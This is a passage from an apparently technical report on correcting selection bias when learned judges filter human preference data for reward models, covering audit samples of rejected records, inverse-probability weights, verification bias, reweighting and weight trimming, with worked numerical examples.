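In a separate one-round test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure, with outside tools, raised it by 3.2. Most of the benefit of human guidance in that test therefore came from better information, which would have improved the labels even if the automatic filter had no bias.

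The human-guided procedure was also selective. Annotators prioritized pairs that a language model had classified as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. The procedure may have removed more contested comparisons than the automatic version did, so its higher score doesn't mean it preserved more of the range of human opinion.

Automatic filtering showed no sign of the runaway decline seen in the worked example. Its score rose in most rounds and was highest in the seventh. One likely reason is that new pairs arrived every round, so the process was closer to the last column of the earlier table than to refiltering the same survivors. The benchmarks might also have missed the problem. They mainly test whether a reward model picks the right response, so a model that turned a 60% preference into a 95% one would score just as well. Most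 of their labels also come from automatic methods, so they may share some of the judges' biases.

A test of selection bias would need to change only the filter. A developer could filter one set of human labels with a learned judge over several rounds and compare the result with a random subset of the same size. The developer would then ask a new group of people to compare the trained models' responses, and check whether the reward models' predicted probabilities matched the share of people who preferred each response. None of the experiments described here ran such a test.

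## Checking a random sample of the rejected data

A developer who saves a random sample of the rejected records can estimate what the filter removed without knowing why. The developer can't distinguish a biased filter from a neutral one using only the kept data, but a few hundred rejected labels are enough to do so.

### Two-phase sampling

In two-phase sampling, survey statisticians take a cheap measurement on every case and an expensive one on a random subsample. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes an early version by Tenenbein (1970), who combined a fallible classifier with an exact one and chose the two sample sizes to balance cost against precision. For a filter, the cheap measurement is the judge's score, the expensive one is a person's review, and the random subsample is the audit sample.

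To turn the sample into an estimate, the developer divides each sampled value by the chance that the record had of entering the sample. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced this estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*:

estimated total = sum of *y*ᵢ / πᵢ over the sampled records

Here *y*ᵢ is the value for record *i* (say, 1 for a "brief" label and 0 for a "long" one) and πᵢ is the record's chance of being sampled. The inverse-probability weight, 1/πᵢ, is the number of records that record *i* represents if it is sampled (*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, 2026).

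The estimator is right on average because a record contributes *y*ᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to *y*ᵢ. Every record must have some chance of entering the sample, but the method needs no assumption about the judge's errors or people's preferences. The developer sets the chances, so there is nothing to estimate or guess. (When the filter has run without an audit, the developer has to estimate the weights from the recorded features, which the next section covers.)

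In the example of brief and long answers, the filter kept 3,000 "brief" labels and 4,500 "long" ones, and rejected 2,500 records. Suppose the developer saves 250 of the rejects at random. About 200 of them will have "brief" labels. Kept records have a weight of 1 and audited rejects a weight of 10, so the estimated share of people who prefer brief answers is

(3,000 + 10 × 200) / 10,000 = 50%

The number of "brief" labels in such a sample typically varies by about 6 between draws. Each label represents 10 records, so the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 60 records out of 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points. This is the error in describing the 10,000 comparisons. If those comparisons are a random sample of the public's choices, the total standard error is about 0.8 points.

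The audit can also be used to estimate the two keep probabilities. The estimated totals are 5,000 labels of each kind, so the filter kept 60% of one kind and 90% of the other. The resulting shift in log-odds is −0.405, with a standard error of about 0.02.

The rejected labels are biased too, in the opposite direction. The odds among the rejects are the true odds multiplied by (1 − *k*₁)/(1 − *k*₀), a formula that Schubert and colleagues give for patients whom doctors did not test. In the example this is 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1 in favour of brevity. A developer who looked only at the rejects would estimate support for brevity at 80%, which is 30 points too high, while using only the kept data would give an estimate 10 points too low. The estimate has to combine both groups, weighting each by its share of all the records.

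### How many records to audit

The standard error falls with the square root of the audit size, and a little faster once the audit covers a large part of the rejects.

| Rejects audited, out of 2,500 | Weight of each | Standard error of the overall share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 25 | 1.0 point |
| 250 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.2 points |

Even 25 records would show that 40% is wrong. By Meng's measure, the 7,500 kept records gave an estimate of the overall share about as accurate as one from 25 random records. Adding 250 audited rejects makes the estimate as accurate as one from about 4,100 random records.

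The estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of rejects the developer audits, and hardly at all on the fraction audited. If the dataset were a thousand times larger, auditing 250 rejects would still give a standard error of about 0.6 points.

A simple random sample may include too few records from a small group to measure that group well. Suppose that 100 of the 2,500 rejected records have prompts in African American Language. A 10% sample would include only about 10 of them, and a share estimated from 10 records has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The developer could instead save all 100, each with a weight of 1, and a random 150 of the other 2,400, each with a weight of 16. The audit would still have 250 records, and the standard error for the whole dataset would rise only from 0.6 to about 0.8 points. Estimates for the whole dataset need the weights because the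 group makes up 40% of the audit but 4% of the rejected records.

A developer can also sample more heavily where the judge predicts people's opinions poorly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Kim's example of two groups of 500 items, the judge accounts for 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 reviews, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. These figures assume that the analyst combines the reviews with the judge's predictions, which a later section explains. The largest saving in Kim's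 comparisons was 12.9%, so the better reason to sample unevenly is to learn about small groups.

When a filter combines votes from several models, the data can be grouped by voting pattern and sampled from each group. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) used three language models to classify administrative texts as research or not. It sorted the texts into six groups by how the models had voted and drew a fixed number from each for people to label. Texts attached to larger sums of money had a greater chance of selection, and the 71 largest research grants and commitments were certain to be included. But 391 texts had no chance of selection, so the sample cannot represent them, however it is weighted.

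Pinterest uses a similar design every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how items with higher risk scores from a safety model are more likely to be sampled, and how weights then correct for these unequal chances. A small constant added to each score gives every item some chance of being sampled, however low its score. A language model labels the sampled items, and the company checks those labels against human judgments. The system has run for more than a year, so sampling guided by a learned model is practical at a large scale, though Pinterest uses it to measure content and not to correct training data.

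### Verification bias

Auditing only the rejects is not enough to measure a judge's accuracy. Medical researchers face the same problem with screening tests. Doctors usually order a biopsy when a scan looks abnormal but seldom when it looks normal, so they rarely discover the cancers that the scan missed. The resulting error in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The judge flags 1,600 of the wrong labels and 800 correct ones. People review every flagged label but only 5% of the rest.

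| | Flagged, all reviewed | Unflagged, total | Unflagged, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,600 | 400 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 800 | 7,200 | 360 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 380 |

Recall is the share of wrong labels that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct labels that it does not flag. Counting only reviewed labels overstates recall at 1,600/1,620, or 98.8%, and understates specificity at 360/1,160, or 31%. Weighting each reviewed, unflagged label by 20 gives the true figures, a recall of 1,600/2,000, or 80%, and a specificity of 7,200/8,000, or 90%.

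The statisticians Begg and Greenes published an equivalent correction in 1983. It applies the error rate among the reviewed cases with a given test result to all the cases with that result. Here, 20 of the 380 reviewed, unflagged labels are wrong, so the method estimates that 7,600 × 20/380 = 400 of all the unflagged labels are wrong. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests, which would suit a filter with three judges.

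The correction can reverse a conclusion. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but 40 of 400 with normal scans do. The biopsies find cancer in 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 40. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detects 91% of cancers and clears 58% of healthy people. After correction, it detects 57% of cancers and clears 91% of healthy people.

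Their main finding is that corrections based on small numbers can be unreliable. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected detection rate would have been 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. The same problem affects audits of a good judge. In the example of wrong labels, reviewing 5% of the unflagged labels would usually find between 12 and 28 errors, which gives an estimated recall between 74% and 87%. Reviewing 1% would cover 76 labels and usually find between one and eight errors, which gives an estimate between 67% and 94%.

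Reviewers' own mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the apparent violations are false. If reviewers in the example marked 2% of correct labels as wrong, they would add 144 false errors to the 400 real ones that the judge missed, and the judge's measured recall would fall from 80% to 75%. Having a second reviewer check every unflagged label that the first one calls wrong would remove most of these false errors.

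The correction assumes that whether people review a label depends only on the judge's flag. It fails if staff choose unflagged labels to check because they look suspicious. Random selection prevents this. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compared the Begg–Greenes method with weighting, filling in the missing results, and its own new resampling methods. When checking depended only on the test result, the new methods gave results comparable to the established ones.

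*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that when whether a result is checked depends only on what the result is, the proportion of positive results that are right is unbiased without correction. In the example, two thirds of the flagged labels are wrong, and a developer can learn this by checking only flagged labels.

None of these accuracy measures shows the direction of the judge's bias. The 800 correct labels it wrongly flagged might favour brief and long answers equally or mostly favour one kind, so an audit has to record which kind of answer each label favoured as well as whether the label was correct.

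### What people found in Skywork's rejected pairs

Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team ran one of the few human checks of what a preference filter rejects. For each of six filters, they took random samples of pairs whose labels the filter would keep and pairs whose labels it would flip, and asked people which response was better. An earlier section gave some of the figures for kept labels, but the flipped labels are more informative about deletion because the filter judged them wrong.

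| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flip | People sided with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% | 43% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% | 39% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% | 40% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% | 21% |
| Model trained only on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% | 12% |
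| Both new models | 86% | 92% | 8% |

The last column is 100% minus the one before it, which assumes that reviewers always chose one response. It shows how often deleting a disputed pair would have removed a label that people endorsed. This would have happened in 43 of every 100 deletions with the smaller older model, and in 8 of every 100 with the final pair of models.

The same figures help explain why flipping labels worked for Skywork but often did badly in Yeh and Li's benchmark. Flipping 100 labels would correct 57 and spoil 43 with the smaller older model, but correct 92 and spoil 8 with the final pair. The two older models together did no better than the larger one alone, while the model trained on human-verified labels did far better than either.

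The check is less informative about lost human opinion. Most of the labels in this pool came from models, so the labels wrongly rejected by the judge were usually another model's. Human labels may be harder for a judge to assess, because people differ in taste as well as in accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also give no sample sizes and no breakdown by type of pair. An average of 8% could hide large differences between types. If nine tenths of the rejects had a wrongful rejection rate of 4% and the other tenth had a rate of 44%, the average would still be 8%, but the filter would be nearly useless on the smaller group. The results don't show whether the wrongly rejected labels favoured one kind of response. Tabulating the reviewers' choices by length, topic and source of the responses would answer both questions and require no extra reviewing.

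The smaller check in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* tested whether its three language-model judges were biased towards full rewrites of a sentence over light corrections. On the 12 pairs of a rewrite and a lighter correction where reviewers had reached a consensus, the reviewers preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the judges 66.7%. The researchers concluded that the judges did not favour rewrites too much. The judges may have favoured them too little, but 12 pairs are too few to settle the direction.

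### Deciding which rejects deserved removal

A filter is supposed to change the data. If 2,000 of the 2,500 rejected labels were careless clicks, restoring the original proportions would undo useful filtering. The developer chooses which population the weights reproduce, and that population should exclude records that deserve removal. So reviewers first have to decide which audited rejects belong in the training data.

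They also have to review a sample of the kept data, because a judge that leans toward long answers will tend to spot careless "brief" labels and miss careless "long" ones. Suppose the original example did contain careless labels, and reviewers would remove 80 of the 200 "brief" labels and 20 of the 50 "long" ones in the audited rejects. The remaining 120 "brief" and 30 "long" labels stand for 1,200 and 300 rejected labels. Reviewers also check 300 of the kept records, each with a weight of 25, and would remove 6 of 120 "brief" labels and 36 of 180 "long" ones.

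| Data | "Brief" | "Long" | Share preferring brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept data as it stands | 3,000 | 4,500 | 40.0% |
| With wrongly rejected records restored | 4,200 | 4,800 | 46.7% |
| With careless kept records removed as well | 4,050 | 3,900 | 50.9% |

Auditing only the rejects would correct about three fifths of the error.

Reviewers should be asked whether each record is a genuine answer from someone who understood the task. Asking whether they agree with the label would lead them to reject sincere minority views, as an agreement filter does. Where the original annotator labeled the same item more than once, those repeated labels are better evidence of sincerity and understanding than a reviewer's opinion.

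In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), language models disputed some of the labels in the datasets, and a person then reviewed a random sample of 500 disputed items and marked each label correct, wrong or ambiguous. If more than half of a dataset's reviewed labels were correct, the researchers put the remaining disputed items back to keep the data close to its original distribution. This rule is crude, because a dataset in which 51% of the disputed labels are correct also gets back the 49% that are wrong or ambiguous. But it is a rare case in which an audit changed what the researchers kept.

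In their audit of pretraining filters, Stranisci and colleagues asked reviewers what harm might follow from keeping a text and from removing it. The reviewers made the same keep-or-remove decision 85% of the time, but because they chose to keep most texts, their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.46. Feedback reviewers could answer the same two questions. A developer should expect similar disagreement about which feedback deserves removal, and can report the results under both a strict and a lenient standard. Feedback reviewers should see kept and rejected records mixed together, without the judge's verdict, so that it doesn't influence them.

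### What to log

An audit is possible only if the developer plans for it before deleting anything. The simplest way to keep a random sample is to give every record a random number before the judge scores it and save each rejected record whose number falls below a set value.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Prompt, both responses and other features, such as the source of the annotators | Finding which kinds of record the filter removes, and asking new people to judge them |
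| Human label | Comparing how often the filter keeps each choice |
| Judge's version, instructions and score | Testing a different threshold or judge on the same records |
| Filter's rule and threshold | Reproducing each decision |
| Random seed and each record's chance of entering the audit | Calculating the weights and confirming that the sample was random |
| Numbers kept and rejected, by label and type of record | Scaling the audit up to the full dataset |

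Some teams already record much of this. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) gives the rule for selecting preference pairs, the random seed and the judge's settings, and states that the pairs are not a random sample of the generated responses. The researchers had also stored the judge's verdicts, so they could later train a second model on the judge's labels for the same pairs without running the judge again. Dobi and colleagues store the threshold for entering each day's sample and the number of views each item received by country and part of the site. They can then estimate results for any of these groups without drawing a new sample.

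Published accounts of commercial models are much less precise. Chalkidis reports that Meta, in describing Llama 3, says it removed pairs with similar responses from the preference data, and later lists other cleaning steps, such as pruning low-quality examples and responses with too many emojis or apologies. It is unclear whether those later steps applied to the preference data, so an outsider can't tell which records went through the filters and can't correct for their effects.

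### When the developer has to delete the rejects

Developers have good reasons to delete some rejected records. Conversations may contain personal information, and users may ask a company to erase them. Some content is illegal to possess or distressing to review. Keeping and reviewing data also costs money, although an audit can be cheap. Liu and colleagues assume in a budgeting example that a human label costs 50 cents. At that price, three people could each review the same 250 rejects for a total of $375. Checking facts or code carefully would cost more.

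The best substitute for the records is a table of counts. A developer who filters after labelling can count the rejected labels by choice and type of record before deleting anything. In the original example, the counts of 2,000 and 500 would measure the filter's lean with no sampling error and without storing any text. Very small counts could still identify someone, so the developer may have to merge some categories. The counts can't show which rejected labels deserved removal, and nobody can later break them down by a feature the developer didn't count.

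Another option is to review the audit sample promptly, save the reviewers' decisions with a few features such as topic, language and length, and then delete the text. This preserves the estimate of wrongful rejections, but no one can later recheck the decisions or have a different group review the same text. Removing names and other identifying details before storage keeps more of the text available, though it may remove the context that explains a preference.

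Deletion can also bias the audit. If people who discuss their health ask to have their data deleted more often than others, the surviving audit records will underrepresent them. The developer can limit the damage by reviewing records soon after collection and by counting how many of each type are deleted. If the developer must delete an entire category, the audit can't sample it and the results apply only to the other categories, so the developer should at least publish the deleted category's size.

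### Keeping some rejects in training

The developer can also add the audit sample to the training data, multiplying each record's loss by its weight, which in the example is 1 for kept records and 10 for audited rejects. On average over the possible random samples, the total loss then equals the loss on all 10,000 records, so the training target is the unfiltered preferences. If reviewers have removed the careless records from both samples, the remaining rejects keep their weight of 10. Unreviewed kept records will still contain careless labels, but the developer can adjust these records' weights to match the error rates in the audit.

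Adding the 250 rejected records without weights would raise the apparent share of people who prefer brief answers only from 40% to 41.3%, because the filter would still keep 64% of "brief" labels and 91% of "long" ones.

Large weights make training less stable, because one careless label with a weight of 10 does as much harm as ten careless labels with a weight of 1. A standard rule of thumb measures the loss of precision by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Dobi and colleagues use it to monitor their samples.

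| Rejects kept at random | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 3,077 |
| 500 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 7,273 |

A developer who wants to train on the rejects should therefore save more of them than an audit requires. Saving 1,000 would still let the filter remove 15% of the data.

Random retention is most valuable when the judge is nearly certain to reject something. If a filter deleted every "brief" label, none would remain to be weighted. If it instead kept a random tenth of its rejects, the developer could recover the original balance by giving each surviving "brief" label a weight of ten. This preserves overlap and limits the damage if the weights are later lost. When every keep probability is at least 0.1, filtering can shift the log-odds by at most ln(10), or about 2.3.

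A medical simulation by Schubert and colleagues offers some support. They varied how patients were selected for testing, from completely at random to entirely on the basis of symptoms and scans, and checked how well a risk score calculated from tested patients ranked the untested ones. The score ranked them well when much of the testing was random, and did worse only when selection became stronger. Applying this result to human feedback is still an analogy, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a reward model on randomly retained, weighted rejects and compares it with one trained on filtered data alone.

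## Reweighting the kept data

A developer who saved no random sample of the rejected records may still know which kinds of record the filter tended to remove, and can give extra weight to the kept records of those kinds. Because every label comes from the kept data, this works only if, within each kind of record, the people whose labels the filter kept have the same preferences as those whose labels it rejected. This assumption is called selection on observables.

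### Calculating the weights

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 comparisons are in mainstream English and 1,000 are in a minority dialect. A filter keeps 80% of the mainstream comparisons and 40% of the dialect ones, leaving 7,200 and 400. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 5.3%.

The most direct correction divides each kept record's loss by its estimated keep probability. If ê(*x*) is the estimated chance that the filter keeps a record with features *x*, the developer minimises

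weighted loss = sum of ℓᵢ / ê(*x*ᵢ) over the kept records

where ℓᵢ is the ordinary training loss on record *i*. The weights here are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for mainstream comparisons and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for dialect ones. The 7,200 then count as 9,000 and the 400 as 1,000, so the dialect's share returns to 10%. These are Horvitz–Thompson weights, except that the developer has to estimate the probabilities instead of setting them. With many features, a logistic regression or a small neural network can predict whether the filter kept each record.

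Recommender systems use the same correction because they collect users' opinions only on the items they show. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) gives two conditions for the weighted loss to be right on average. The estimated probabilities must be correct, and every relevant case must have had some chance of appearing.

Weighting reduces precision only slightly in this example. The effective sample size is 10,000² / (7,200 × 1.25² + 400 × 2.5²), or about 7,270, compared with 7,600 kept records. But that figure applies to averages over the whole dataset, and estimates for dialect speakers still come from only 400 comparisons, whatever their weight.

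Post-stratification gives the same result using only counts. Each record's weight is its group's share of the original data divided by its share of the kept data, which is 10%/5.26% = 1.9 for the dialect and 90%/94.7% = 0.95 for mainstream English. The dialect weight is again twice the mainstream weight, and a weighted average depends only on that ratio.

The number of groups grows quickly when weighting uses several characteristics. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, adjusted a million invented Korean profiles to match official statistics. Combining two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces gave 204 groups. Post-stratification needs a population total for each group, while raking needs only the totals for each characteristic.

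Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of totals at a time and repeats. Suppose the original comparisons were also split equally between cooking and health, and that after weighting by dialect, the kept records count as 4,375 cooking and 5,625 health comparisons. The developer rescales both topics to 5,000, which might move the dialect total from 1,000 to 984. Repeating the two adjustments brings both sets of totals close to their targets within a few rounds. However, if the filter mainly removed dialect questions about cooking, raking could match both sets of totals and still leave those questions too rare.

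A classifier can also supply the weights. The developer trains it on equal numbers of kept and unfiltered records to predict which dataset each came from. If *c*(*x*) is the predicted probability that a record came from the unfiltered data, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) / (1 − *c*(*x*))

This density ratio estimates how many times more common that kind of record is in the unfiltered data than in the kept data. An accurate classifier would give dialect comparisons a probability of about 0.655, and 0.655/0.345 is again about 1.9.

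| Method | Weight | What the developer must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep probability | 1 / ê(*x*) | Features of kept and rejected records, with the filter's decision |
| Post-stratification | Original share / kept share | Original count for each group |
| Raking | Product of the repeated adjustments | Original totals for each characteristic |
| Density ratio | *c*(*x*) / (1 − *c*(*x*)) | Features of a random sample of unfiltered records |

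### Choosing the totals to match

A developer who has lost the original counts could take totals from usage logs or a census, but the result would depend on the source. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, matched its sample to estimates of the AI-using population. Matching it to all adults would have made the respondents look more like people who don't use AI. Song and Hong found that group shares in their synthetic profiles differed by at most 1.81 percentage points from the resident register for April 2026 and by at most 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

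As with an audit, the developer should first subtract from the totals the records that deserved removal. Otherwise the weights would restore the influence of records that the filter rightly removed.

### DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

The clearest industrial precedent for reweighting filtered data comes from DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In 2022 OpenAI described how it used learned classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. To test the classifiers, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that this was because the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifiers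 themselves may have been biased.

The filters examined only the images, so the captions provided a separate measure of what the filters had removed. After filtering, captions containing "woman" were 14% less frequent and captions containing "man" were 6% less frequent. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell filtered from unfiltered images and used the density-ratio formula above to compute the weights. With these weights, both changes shrank to about 1% in size.

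After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples found earlier. The caption figures describe the weighted training data, not the pictures the model generated. The weights also improved most but not all of the keywords OpenAI checked.

OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, adding only a linear layer to a small version of CLIP, which represents images and text in the same numerical form. A stronger classifier might have learned the filters' exact rule. Any image that passes a fixed filter has a keep probability of 1, and the filters removed about 5% of the data, so a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would have given every kept image the same weight, 0.95, and corrected nothing. A weak classifier distinguishes only broad categories, so it can detect that images of women have become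 scarcer and raise the weight of all that remain.

Ordinary pictures of women then stand in for the removed ones. This suits an image filter, because the developer wants the model to draw women without learning from sexual images. The substitution is riskier for human feedback, because the comparisons a judge kept may show different preferences than the comparisons it rejected.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less selective and used narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). According to the card, the change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though it gives no figures for either effect. OpenAI had plenty of room to loosen the filters because most of the images that the DALL·E 2 filters removed did not break its rules. Keeping such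 images is better than weighting substitutes for them, because the model can learn from their content.

### When keeping depends on the label

Weights based on the prompt cannot correct the bias in the original example of brief and long answers. Suppose that people are evenly split on every kind of prompt, and that the filter always keeps 60% of "brief" labels and 90% of "long" ones. The filter then keeps 75% of the records for every kind of prompt, so every kept record gets a weight of 1.33. The 3,000 "brief" labels count as 4,000 and the 4,500 "long" ones as 6,000, so the estimated share of "brief" labels stays at 40%. If the filter kept some topics more often than others, the weights would restore the mix of topics but not the split of opinion within each.

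Weights that also depended on the label would work. Weighting each kept "brief" label by 1/0.6 and each kept "long" label by 1/0.9 makes each side count as 5,000 labels, with an effective sample size of 7,200. But the developer can calculate those weights only with a saved count of the rejected labels of each kind. Training on the weighted records also requires the kept "brief" labels to come from the same sorts of comparison as the rejected ones.

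*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measures how much weighting reduces a gap caused by selection. The paper tests whether a language model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, reflects how the model reaches an answer. The test changes one intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and checks whether the model then gives the new correct answer. Some researchers run such tests only on problems that the model originally got right, which is a form of selection.

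GLM-5.3 passed the test on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 it had originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan tried to recover the 50.7% figure from those 515 problems alone, weighting them by the number of editable operations, a rough measure of difficulty. A logistic model of the keep probability lowered the estimate to 56.4%, closing 23% of the gap, and using a separate keep probability for each number of operations lowered it to 55.5%, closing 34%.

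The usual diagnostics did not show that most of the bias remained. With the logistic model, the largest weight was only 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. Effective sample size measures random error and cannot detect an unrecorded cause of selection. Even among problems with eight operations, for example, the pass rate was 50% for those originally answered correctly and 41.5% for all of them. An agreement filter could leave a larger or smaller share of its bias uncorrected, depending on how well the recorded features explain its decisions.

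### Hard thresholds and lost overlap

Many filters delete everything below a fixed score. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited one that keeps the 30% of web images that best match their captions according to CLIP. The filter was more likely to exclude data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of the groups it excluded at higher rates were already scarce in the unfiltered data.

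Weights could restore the size of each group in such a dataset, because some records from each group passed the filter. But each image-caption pair has a keep probability of either 0 or 1, so the weight for a removed pair would be 1/0, and there is no kept copy to apply it to. Weighting by group avoids this problem but assumes that the kept members of a group resemble the removed ones.

In the dialect example, suppose the 400 kept comparisons contain only slight traces of the dialect and the 600 rejected ones use it heavily. If 30% of people in the kept comparisons and 60% in the rejected ones prefer a reply in the dialect, the group's true share is 48%. Reweighting restores the group to 10% of the dataset, but its apparent support for dialect replies stays at 30%. Song and Hong make the same point about surveys, and cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region,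 sex and age barely reduced systematic bias.

An agreement filter with a fixed judge loses overlap on every pair because it keeps only the labels that match the judge's choice. With label counts, the developer could correct the average over a group of similar pairs, but no weighting of the kept data can recover how people divided on a particular pair.

Filtering can also remove a group entirely. Post-stratification worked for Song and Hong because none of their 204 groups was empty. A developer with an empty group can merge it with a similar one or exclude it from the target population and report the exclusion. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025), which uses inverse-probability weights to train models of treatment effects, notes that weighting cannot supply outcomes where there is no overlap.

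### Extreme weights and trimming

Very low keep probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. The resulting large weights can dominate an estimate (*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, 2025). Developers often trim the weights, capping them at a chosen maximum. This reduces random error but brings back some of the bias.

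Suppose the filter had kept only 1% of the 1,000 dialect comparisons. The ten survivors would each need a weight of 100.

| Weights | Dialect's share of the weighted data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 7,210 |
| Capped at 10 | 1.1% | 6,760 |
| Capped at 30 | 3.2% | 4,270 |
| Full | 10% | 900 |

Full weights restore the dialect's share, but ten people's choices then determine a tenth of the training signal. Capping the weights at 10 preserves most of the precision but leaves the dialect with about a ninth of its original share. No cap is right for every purpose, so the developer should report results under several caps.

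In a far more extreme case, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used weights to correct for a different shift, in which a language model's responses drift during training away from those that people compared. Each weight was the probability of a pair of responses under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. These ratios multiply over every token, so they can become enormous or tiny. They reduced the variation by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01.

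Their method increased a small model's win rate at summarisation from 62.9% to between 71.4% and 73.6%, as judged by a reward model used in place of people. Most of that gain may have come from also updating the penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and updating only the penalty reached 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model raised this to between 68.6% and 71.7%, so the nearly flat weights contributed roughly one to four points.

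### Whether weights survive long training

Even correct weights may have little effect on a neural network. In the earlier example of recipes and health questions, a model that could tell the topics apart learned both preferences correctly without weights. Weights matter when the model is too simple or has too little data, because they determine which errors training prioritizes.

A large network may also fit every label in its training set. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and multiplied the loss for one animal by factors as extreme as 256. The weights strongly affected the networks' predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. This also happened when the researchers flipped 5% of the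 labels, because the networks memorised the wrong ones.

Once a network fits every example, it can reduce all the losses towards zero without trading one against another. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the example weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Changing the data itself had a lasting effect. Networks trained on fewer cats predicted fewer cats, and giving those cats more weight did not correct this.

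Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained mathematically why the influence of the weights fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proved that weights can keep their influence if the loss approaches zero slowly enough. The usual reward-model loss, −log σ(*z*), shrinks exponentially as the reward gap *z* grows, so it is the type of loss for which that influence fades.

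But training seldom lasts that long in practice. Byrd and Lipton also tested the language model BERT at recognising paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually train BERT for three or four. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit. In ordinary training, a network learns distinctions between common classes first, while weighting lets it learn those between rare classes at about the same time. In their experiment on four handwritten digits, with 100 images of each common digit and ten of each rare one, the unweighted network began to tell the rare digits apart only around step 183. The weighted network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

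### Weights in preference training

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that weights human comparisons by a learned judge's keep probabilities and measures the effect on a trained model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that people who like a response may not copy it or show their approval in any other way. Other recent work shows that weights can change the results of preference training.

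The strongest evidence comes from Driss, Frick and colleagues' *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). They trained reward models on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers. They also had 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding that they trusted more. For each training comparison, they calculated how a small change in its weight would affect the finished model's loss on the trusted set, then adjusted the weights and repeated the process.

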